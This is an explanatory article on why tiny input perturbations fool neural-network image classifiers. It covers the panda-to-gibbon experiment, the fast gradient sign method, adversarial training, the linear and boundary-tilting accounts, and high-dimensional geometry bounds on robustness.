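# Why small input changes fool neural-network classifiers, and how far missing context explains it

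## What it means for a classifier to be oversensitive

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda", "school bus" or "gibbon". Most current classifiers are neural networks. A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and training adjusts the settings of those steps on labelled pictures to make its outputs match the labels. These classifiers do well on ordinary photographs. Since 2013, however, researchers have known how to make changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly, often with high confidence. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The network is oversensitive in the sense that its output changes in response to a difference that should not affect the label.

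Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Some explanations concern the arithmetic of networks, the geometry of the data or the patterns that training picks out. Another, closer to common sense, is that networks lack context. On this view, a person would not mistake a panda for a gibbon because the person knows what pandas are like and what surrounds the animal. Comparing these explanations requires some definitions and an understanding of what the early experiments found.

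### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high is 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel (Krishna, 2026). Programs usually shrink the picture and rescale these numbers, for instance to run from 0 to 1, before classifying it. Many networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Each such picture is a single point in a space with 150,528 axes, and editing the picture moves the point some distance in some direction.

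The simplest classifier only multiplies and adds. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) use the example of a picture with 32 × 32 pixels and three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, and ten possible labels. The classifier holds 3,072 weights for each label. To score a label, it multiplies each number in the picture by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. The formula for all ten scores is f(x, W) = Wx + b, where x is the picture, W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. A deep network stacks many steps of this kind, with a simple non-linear function between them, and also ends with one raw score per label, called a logit.

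A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits, the probability of label i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

Suppose a network with only three labels gives "panda" a logit, or raw score, of 5, "gibbon" 3 and "bus" 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the gibbon logit rises from 3 to 6 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become 27%, 73% and less than 1%, and the network's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon". The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these" unless its designers included that as a label.

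A classifier chooses the label with the highest logit. A decision boundary is the set of points where two labels tie for the highest logit, so crossing it changes the label. A linear classifier's boundaries are flat. Georgia Tech's deep-learning course, *CS 4803 / 7643*, describes them as hyperplanes (the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line on a page) that divide the space of pictures. A deep network's boundaries can curve. A classifier is oversensitive if its boundary is very close to ordinary pictures in at least some directions.

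### Measuring a small change

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to picture x, and δ for a list of changes, one for each number in the picture. If the classifier labels x correctly, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a whole list of changes as a single number, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. The formula relies on ε being small enough that x and x + δ have the same right answer, and it has no term for human observers.

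Most papers measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, so a limit of 4/255 lets an attacker move every number in the picture by up to four steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank changes differently. Moving all 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1, though the result may be hard to see. Changing one number from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of only 1, but the largest possible L-infinity norm.

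By convention, the budgets depend on the data. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared models under the usual limits of L-infinity 4/255 for ImageNet and either L-infinity 8/255 or L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, the L2 budget allows a change of a little over 2/255 in each colour value. All of these limits are rather rough stand-ins for what people would fail to notice or would disregard.

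Attacks also differ in whether the attacker wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one chosen beforehand (a targeted attack). Both kinds rely on the loss, which training is meant to reduce and which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), an untargeted attacker changes the picture to raise the loss for the true label, while a targeted attacker changes it to lower the loss for the chosen label. Both can use the gradient, which gives, for every number in the picture, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how steeply.

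Computing the gradient directly requires full access to the network. An attacker without that access can often build an adversarial example on another model and use it on the target, because examples made for one model tend to fool others, a tendency called transfer.

### The discovery, and the panda

The idea of evading a classifier is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and to 2004 papers on linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to find adversarial examples efficiently. One of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep networks for images were vulnerable to them.

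In their targeted attack, they took a picture and a wrong label and searched for the change with the smallest L2 length that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. In one set of photographs of quite different things, the classifier labeled every altered version "ostrich", although the changes were invisible to the eye.

The more informative result came from MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues measured each distortion as a typical change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can be compared directly with the standard deviation of random noise. Crafted distortions of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%. The search continues until it finds a change that works, so the 0% is expected, but the small size of the change is surprising. With random noise of 0.1, the same kind of small network misclassified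 only between 0% and 2.8% of digits. Even with noise of 1, which makes the digits hard to read, it still labelled 51% of them correctly. Noise about sixteen times as large as the crafted change therefore caused about half as many errors. Size alone cannot explain this difference, which depends on the direction of the change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda and computed the gradient of the loss for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They then moved every pixel value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. This step corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. They reported that GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3%.

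GoogLeNet classified the pattern of changes, given by itself as an image, as "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. So the pattern did not contain a faint gibbon, or at least not one that GoogLeNet could recognize without the panda. The attack was also untargeted, meaning it did not aim for "gibbon" or any other particular label.

High confidence in the wrong answer is typical, though the panda alone is weak evidence of this because it is one photograph and the network was not very sure of it to begin with. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger budget of 0.25, which still leaves the digits easy for people to read. They fooled one network on 89.4% of test digits, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

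### Training against the worst case

The obvious remedy is to put adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for the network settings θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training looks for settings that make the worst nearby loss small:

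min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum represents the attack, which looks for the allowed change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the network to keep the loss low even under that change. The inner search starts from a point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any number outside the budget back within it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around single pictures and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks would not find changes that raised the loss much more.

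If the worst-case loss is small for a picture, no change within the budget can fool the network on it. Training has not come close to achieving this for all pictures. Bunzel's survey covers 186 adversarially trained models. The 30 built for ImageNet average 73.1% accuracy on clean pictures and 46.7% under attack, and their clean accuracy is about 8.5 points lower than that of ordinarily trained models of matching designs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares people with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, not all of them in Bunzel's survey. The classifiers score between 71% and 80% on clean pictures and between 42% and 62% under attack, and their categories still differ from people's. Adversarial training reduces oversensitivity a good deal, but adversarially trained ImageNet models still lose a sizeable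 share of their correct answers under a change of at most four steps in 255.

### What an explanation has to account for

Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for how widespread they are. Linear spam filters have them, and so do deep image networks of many designs. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve separately trained networks, an attack on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of digits. This is evidence against the idea that each network has a few quirks of its own that averaging would cancel. The researchers found a partial exception in a simple model that responds only to inputs near a stored pattern. The attack still fooled it on 55.4% of digits, but the model's confidence in those mistakes averaged only 1.2%. However, it generalised poorly to new pictures.

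Szegedy and colleagues found that networks resist random noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, the networks still failed on 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% without such training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the failure rate to 17.9%. A good explanation should show what makes some directions harmful and why random noise so rarely falls along them. In the linear account, many tiny effects add up in these directions because they all push the same way.

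Transfer between networks is harder to explain if adversarial examples are accidents of one network's training. Networks with different designs, or with no training pictures in common, often misclassify the same altered picture and tend to give it the same wrong label. In one comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, a deep network and a much simpler linear model agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time when both were wrong. Some changes also carry over from picture to picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single, barely visible patterns that fool a network when added to most natural images, and that work on other networks too. These results suggest that the cause is something the networks share, whether in the data, the task or the way they compute.

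Finally, people seem to be immune. According to NIST, humans still recognise the altered picture as a member of its original class. This evidence is limited, though, because people have mostly faced changes designed to fool networks. An attacker can compute a network's gradient and use it to search for the most damaging change, but nobody can do that to a human visual system.

### Three things that "context" can mean

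The claim that networks fail for lack of context appeals to this last fact, but it runs together at least three different ideas.

Context can mean the scene, which is everything in the picture other than the object to be labelled. The Stanford slides list context in roughly this sense among the standard difficulties of image classification. A train is out of place in an office, so the office is a reason to check the label "train". An ordinary classifier receives this information because the background pixels are part of its input, but an attacker who may change every pixel can alter the background too. The scene also does not always determine the label. Pandas and gibbons both live in Asian forests, so a few trees behind the animal would do little to rule out "gibbon".

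Context can also mean knowledge of which labels make sense. Someone told that a pictured panda is a gibbon can object that gibbons have long arms and no black patches around the eyes. This plausibility check tests a proposed label against other knowledge and may reject it. It could work even on a picture with no background. Softmax doesn't perform this check, since it only divides probability among the labels on the list.

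The remaining sense is awareness that a picture may be damaged or that someone may have tampered with it. A person who sees a speckled photograph of a panda will usually attribute the speckle to the camera or the file, not to the animal. Some engineered defences are designed to make a similar distinction. Bunzel mentions detectors that flag suspicious inputs before or alongside the classifier, and such a detector could catch the altered panda without any information about pandas. But this awareness probably does not explain why people identify the altered panda correctly, because they cannot see the alteration.

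## How tiny changes to many inputs add up

A change too small to see at any one pixel can still have a large total effect, because a classifier adds up contributions from all the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues made this the core of their explanation of adversarial examples, arguing that networks are fragile because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Earlier speculation had blamed almost the opposite, the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, which might leave tiny pockets of wrong answers scattered through the space of pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation does not depend on what a picture shows, so if it were complete, missing context would play no part.

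### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

Take a linear classifier with two labels, "panda" and "gibbon". Its answer depends on the gibbon logit minus the panda logit. Each logit is a weighted sum, so the difference is one too:

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Here n is how many numbers the picture holds. The classifier answers "gibbon" when s(x) is above zero. Now let an attacker change every number by at most ε. The most effective choice is to raise each number that has a positive weight by ε and to lower each number that has a negative weight by ε. Every term then moves in the attacker's favour, and the score rises by

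ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, this equals εmn. The effect grows with n even though the limit ε on the change to each input stays the same.

For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, a single step in an image file's pixel values, each number contributes only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, to the change in the score. Together they contribute about 5.9. Under softmax, increasing the difference between two logits by 5.9 multiplies the odds of "gibbon" against "panda" by about 365.

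Random changes of the same size affect the score far less. If the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin, most of the contributions cancel. The expected change in the score is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is 0.01/255 × √n, or about 0.015. The aligned change is larger by a factor of √n, about 388, even though both patterns move every number by exactly one step and so have the same size under either norm. This difference accounts for the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues found between crafted changes and random noise, and it helps explain why training on noisy digits gave so little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, so a noisy picture is often no harder for the network than a clean one.

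The same arithmetic gives the smallest budget that can flip the answer:

ε = |s(x)| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A linear classifier is fragile when its scores on ordinary pictures are small compared with the sum of the absolute values of its weights. When the input change is measured by the L2 norm, the scores are compared with the length of the weight vector instead.

### Why a deep network behaves almost like one sum

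A deep network consists largely of many weighted sums rather than a single one. Its most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so for any given picture some units are on and the rest are off. If a change to the picture switches none of them, the whole network acts as one weighted sum, whose weights are the entries of its gradient. A larger change switches some units and so alters the weights, but a change of one or two steps in 255 may switch too few units to change most of the sum.

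Goodfellow and colleagues note that engineers designed ReLUs and several other popular units to behave in very linear ways because this makes networks easier to train. Even with sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs, engineers tune the network to keep the units mostly in the range where their response is nearly linear.

The researchers tested their idea with an attack that would be exactly optimal if the network were linear. This "fast gradient sign method", which produced the altered panda, adds the change

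δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss. The method takes only this one step. If the network curved sharply, the gradient at the start would be a poor guide to the loss at the end of the step, and the attack would often fail. In fact it worked on a wide variety of models. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10, for example, misclassified 87.15% of test pictures at a budget of 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. The pixel values in that experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

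When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε, the size of the change, along a fixed direction, they found wrong answers over continuous stretches rather than in isolated pockets. This helps explain transfer, where a change that fools one network also fools another. The change only has to point roughly along the second network's gradient to cause errors, and networks that learn the same task from similar data may well have similar gradients. The researchers acknowledged that this does not explain all the mistakes that networks share.

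Near-linearity helps an attacker, but a network can be fragile without it. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, recall that networks trained against one-step attacks become somewhat resistant to them but still fail against attacks that take many steps. Near-linearity is also avoidable. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can in principle keep its output constant around each training picture and still give different pictures different labels, but ordinary training does not reward it for doing so.

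### What the number of inputs does not explain

The main objection to the linear account concerns the numerator in the formula for the smallest budget, which is the ordinary score w·x. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this score grows with the number of inputs, as the denominator does, provided that the pixel values and weights keep the same distribution. The ratio then stays constant, and a larger picture is no easier to attack.

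They tested this on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels multiplied the number of inputs by more than 50, and the error rate on unaltered digits was 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The test favours their argument somewhat, since enlarging a digit mostly repeats existing information. Still, it shows that more inputs don't always make a classifier more fragile.

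Suppose that the pixel scale in the worked example is shifted so that mid-grey is 0, and that each number in a picture lies 0.25 away from it. If every number pushed the score in the same direction, the score would be 0.01 × 0.25 × 150,528, or about 376, and the attacker's change of 5.9 would hardly matter. If the numbers agreed with the weights no better than chance, the score would typically be about 1, and a change of 5.9 would easily outweigh it. The attack can succeed whenever the agreement is less than about 1/64 of the maximum. This threshold is ε divided by 0.25, so it does not depend on n.

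Small changes to many inputs do not fool every linear classifier. Tanay and Griffin's toy problem has two classes of 100 × 100 pictures. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned weights near zero for the left half and nearly equal weights for the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also call that picture borderline.

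Tanay and Griffin also doubted that the linear classifiers in the original experiments fail in the same way as deep networks. Goodfellow's team had raised a linear classifier's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99% by changing each pixel by up to 0.25, a quarter of the full range. But changes of that size are plainly visible, and the weights that determine them look like an average 3 minus an average 7, so the attack partly turns one digit into the other. The change that fooled GoogLeNet on the panda was invisible and looked like noise, so an explanation of the digit errors does not necessarily apply to the panda.

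### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies very close to the data, and they described how this can happen without harming accuracy. Real pictures occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. The boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but it also extends outside it, where no training pictures constrain its position.

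Suppose a classifier has only two inputs: x₁, which is +1 for gibbons and −1 for pandas, and x₂, which is within a thousandth of 0 for both. A classifier with the score x₁ labels every picture correctly, and an attacker has to move a picture a distance of 1 to reach the boundary. A classifier with the score x₁ + 100x₂ also labels every picture correctly, but an attacker can reach its boundary by changing x₂ by about 0.01. The boundary is now so tilted that it is almost parallel to the line joining the two classes, rather than perpendicular to it. Tilting it has made the weights much larger while barely changing the scores of ordinary pictures.

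The researchers measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns a picture to the class whose average picture is closer. In one calculation, the variance of the data was a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 9° to 81° changed the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

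In their experiments with 3s and 7s, the tilt depended on regularisation, a training penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting accidents of its data. The angle was about 5% of a right angle with the strongest regularisation and 92% with the weakest. Accuracy on new digits was highest at a level between the two. The strongly tilted classifiers, though linear, had the strongest adversarial examples, with barely visible, noise-like changes resembling the panda's. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks are a symptom of overfitting, but they admitted that they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively.

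The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The arithmetic of aligned changes holds for any weighted sum, and it explains why direction matters so much more than size and why a single gradient step is so often enough to fool a classifier. But linear behaviour and a large number of inputs do not make a classifier vulnerable by themselves. Its ordinary scores must also be small relative to its weights, and a tilted boundary is one way this can happen. The tilting account does not show why training would tilt the boundary of a deep network. Overfitting also does not easily explain why the same changes fool separately trained networks, since those networks would have to overfit in much the same way.

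Neither account distinguishes the animal's pixels from the background's. Background pixels enter the sum like any others, so they give the classifier more evidence and an attacker more pixels to change.

### Theorems about random weights

Trained weights depend on the data in ways that are hard to analyse exactly, so several groups have studied networks whose weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, a standard way to set up a network before training. The network has a single output, whose sign is the label. The theorems give a distance within which some change to the input reverses the sign.

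For a single weighted sum, the result follows from the arithmetic above. Random weights agree with a picture only by chance, so the ordinary score grows with √n, while the effect of a change aligned with the weights grows with n. Tanay and Griffin's objection does not apply here, because they assume that the agreement between weights and pictures stays fixed as n grows. An L2 change of about ‖x‖/√n reverses the score's sign, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the picture as a list of numbers. For 150,528 inputs, that change is about 0.26% of the picture's length.

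Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved nearly the same bound for ReLU networks with several layers. For any fixed input, following the gradient over a distance of ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as the network grows. Their networks are fully connected, meaning every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The number of layers is fixed, and each layer must be far narrower than the one before it.

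Bubeck and colleagues later relaxed the condition on width. They allowed a two-layer network to have many more units than inputs and showed that one gradient step is enough to fool it. With smooth units and an input of length √n, the gradient has a length of about 1, but it changes from place to place at a rate of only about 1/√n. The gradient therefore barely changes over any step much shorter than the input, so the network is close to linear over that step. They describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis.

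Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. ReLU units make the gradient jump when they switch, but the proof shows that the jumps stay small in total. The result needs a limit on depth because, if the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random ReLU network gives almost the same output for every input, so small changes don't flip its answer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, then removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any kind of unit. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the direction of the gradient, not in every direction around the picture.

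Image networks usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The earlier proofs do not cover these layers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) shows that random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth also have adversarial examples, again with no upper limit on width. For units whose output changes sign when their input does, only the first layer has to be random and convolutional, and the later layers can have any weights chosen independently of it. The proof relies on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces, and gives no method for finding the change.

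The distance in Daniely's theorem depends on c, the number of channels, or values stored at each position. It is of order ‖x‖/√c in the worst case and shorter for typical inputs. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the guarantee is weak for raw photographs.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduced the distance to the order of ‖x‖/√n, where n again counts all the inputs, for pictures whose values are mostly not close to zero. This is essentially the shortest distance possible, because even a single random weighted sum needs a change of that order. One gradient step achieves it with probability at least 95%. The proof requires smooth units, which rules out the ReLU itself but not its smooth variants, a fixed number of layers, and widths that do not increase too much from one layer to the next. Every layer, including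 the input, must also have at least a constant times log(p) channels, where p is the number of positions. For a 224 × 224 picture, log(p) is about 11, so three colour channels are probably too few.

### From random weights to trained ones

A random network cannot distinguish pandas from gibbons, so reversing its output does not cause an error in the usual sense. The theorems show that these designs are sensitive before they have processed any data, so training does not have to create the sensitivity, although it could remove it. Random networks are fragile because their weights agree with the pictures no better than chance, and training improves that agreement. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

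In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, with every picture scaled to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they tried, they found an adversarial example a few units away. The theoretical scale ‖x‖/√n is 1 here, so the trained networks were fragile to a roughly similar degree.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training can produce an easily fooled network even when a more robust one fits the same data. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps on examples that are nearly at right angles to one another. For such data, the paper constructs a network that labels every training example correctly and can be fooled only by a change of order √n, comparable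 to the length of the example itself. Training converges to a different network. With roughly √n random training examples, a change of order n^(1/4) is enough to fool it, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 150,528 inputs, the two distances are about 388 and 20, leaving out unknown constants.

The harmful change in this theorem is a sum of small amounts of every training example, each added or subtracted according to the example's label, so small effects accumulate over examples as well as over pixels. The same pattern, with its sign reversed for one of the two classes, works on every training example. Because it depends only on the training data, it also works on any network that this kind of training could produce. The theorem reproduces, in a simple setting, both transfer between networks and the universal patterns that fool a network on most pictures.

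Vardi and colleagues assumed that the training set is small relative to the number of inputs, and they proved fragility only at the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions for data that fall into well-separated clusters. They showed that a trained two-layer network labels new examples accurately, but adding a single small pattern to those examples makes it mislabel them. A robust network also exists for these data. The result counts against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that strong adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, because these networks are provably fragile without any overfitting that harms their accuracy.

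Both theorems about trained networks apply only to two-layer networks. They also assume data for which a robust network is known to exist, and do not show whether one exists for photographs.

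## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes these errors unavoidable

Theorems about networks don't rule out a different kind of classifier doing better, but a broader argument applies to every classifier. In a space with many dimensions, even a small set of errors can lie close to almost every point. If this holds for photographs, a classifier that makes a few mistakes on ordinary pictures would also make mistakes very near most of the pictures it gets right, and a better design or more context would help only by removing almost all of the mistakes on ordinary pictures.

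### Why a rare error can be close to almost everything

The argument rests on a property of high-dimensional shapes called concentration of measure. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere of radius 1, one half of the surface plus everything within 0.14 of that half covers 57% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, it covers more than 99%.

The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so in 500 dimensions a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. One coordinate measures how far the point lies above or below the edge of the painted half. For nearly all points, this coordinate is within about three times 0.045 of zero, so nearly all points lie close to the edge. This holds however the sphere is cut in half.

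Now let the painted region be a small cap that contains a classifier's errors and covers 0.1% of the surface. Each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√500, and 0.1% of a bell curve lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The cap therefore starts at a height of 3.09/√500, or about 0.14. Most points have a height near zero, so the nearest error is about 0.14 away on average. By comparison, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives the median distance between two random points on this sphere as √2, or about 1.41.

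A single cap is the best arrangement for the classifier. Mathematicians have proved that no other region of the same size is farther, on average, from the rest of the sphere. Results of this kind are called isoperimetric inequalities.

The same thing happens with strings of zeros and ones. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that an attacker who can flip on the order of √n bits in an n-bit string can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. For example, suppose a classifier of 10,000-bit strings fails only on strings with at least 5,116 ones, which are about 1% of all strings. Half of all strings have at least 5,000 ones, so an attacker can make the classifier fail on any of these by flipping at most 116 bits.

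### The two-sphere experiment

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first posted as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input is a list of 500 numbers giving a point on one of two spheres, which have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. Checking whether the point is more than 1.15 from the centre would always give the right answer.

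The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then started from random points on the inner sphere and followed the gradient of the loss, returning to the sphere after each step so that the right answer never changed. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. Among 10,000 random points on the same sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors this way.

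Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier on this task, the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where μ is the error rate on that sphere and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. Reducing the error rate helps very slowly. Going from 0.1% to one in 10 million raises the limit only from 0.14 to 0.23. The researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs, and while the networks still made enough errors to count, their distances stayed close to the limit.

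A simpler network computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates, and it is correct everywhere only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, more than half of its weights were outside this range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the weights that are too high largely offset those that are too low. An attacker can cause an error by choosing a point with most of its length in the coordinates with the worst weights.

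According to Gilmer and colleagues, a classifier can become much more robust on this task only by making fewer ordinary errors. They also concluded that the task's adversarial examples have no distinguishing feature that a detector could find, because most errors of any kind are close to some correctly classified point. If the same were true of photographs, knowing that an image might have been tampered with would be of little use.

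However, the bound only limits how far away errors can be if the classifier makes any, so it does not make errors unavoidable. The simpler network became perfect with unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* describes a method that learns a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest number of examples.

### A limit for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for pictures whose numbers run from 0 to 1, which are points in a cube with n dimensions. Suppose a classifier gives the label "panda" to at most half of the cube. Pick a random picture from the panda class. With probability at least

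1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

either the classifier mislabels the picture or it gives a different label to some point within an L2 distance of ε. Here U is the highest density of the panda class, on a scale where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1. The theorem assumes that U is finite and that the classifier labels every point in the cube. It assumes nothing about how the classifier works or how anyone trained it.

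If U is 1, at least 99.97% of pandas are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. That distance is very small for pictures of 150,528 numbers, where opposite corners of the cube are 388 apart. But the guarantee depends heavily on U. If the pandas are spread evenly over 99.8% of the range of each number, with none in the rest of the cube, U is about 10¹³¹. An L-infinity limit of 4/255 allows an L2 change of up to 6.1, and at that distance the formula gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Photographs are far more concentrated than this, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

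Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways around the theorem. If pictures lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite. The theorem then applies only if random noise spreads the pictures out, and that noise counts towards the total change. A classifier that can answer "don't know" may also get around the theorem, because it can reserve its other labels for a small part of the cube. An attacker could still push good pictures into the "don't know" region.

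The theorem covers any rule for assigning labels to pictures, including the judgement of a person, who also receives a high-dimensional input when looking at a photograph. Most points in the cube look like static, so a person would call far less than half of it "panda". If the guarantee held for photographs at distances too small to see, people would have to misjudge most pandas or change their answers when the picture looked the same to them. They do neither, so the theorem must guarantee nothing about photographs at such distances. Geometry alone therefore does not make invisible adversarial examples inevitable.

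### Dimension and complexity

Experiments on real pictures support the same conclusion. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a set of errors as far as possible from ordinary MNIST digits. They found a region that contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. The network's errors were therefore much closer to ordinary digits than its error rate required.

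Tanay and Griffin had shown that enlarging digits need not make a linear classifier easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues proved a version of this for all classifiers. Replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies both the best achievable robustness and the picture's L2 length by b. Ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool on the larger digits, but the researchers attribute this to weak training. With adversarial training, the distance needed to fool the networks grew roughly as the theorem predicts.

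Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs. Both datasets have ten classes and nearly the same number of inputs per image, 3,136 and 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that the complexity of the pictures matters more than their dimension, and that nobody can calculate the exact limit for real photographs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly considers the sphere bound unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

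### Why random noise misses the nearby errors

High dimension does explain why errors so close to a picture can go unnoticed. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered a picture at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. If random noise moves the picture to a point chosen evenly from a ball of radius δ around it, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

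½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

This shrinks exponentially as n grows. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, it is about one in 10 million.

The researchers then tested trained networks and found adversarial examples for 94.2% of ImageNet pictures with one standard network, ResNet50. For each of these pictures, they also tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the adversarial change. The network misclassified only 2.5% of the pictures even once. Testing a classifier with random noise would therefore miss most of its weak points.

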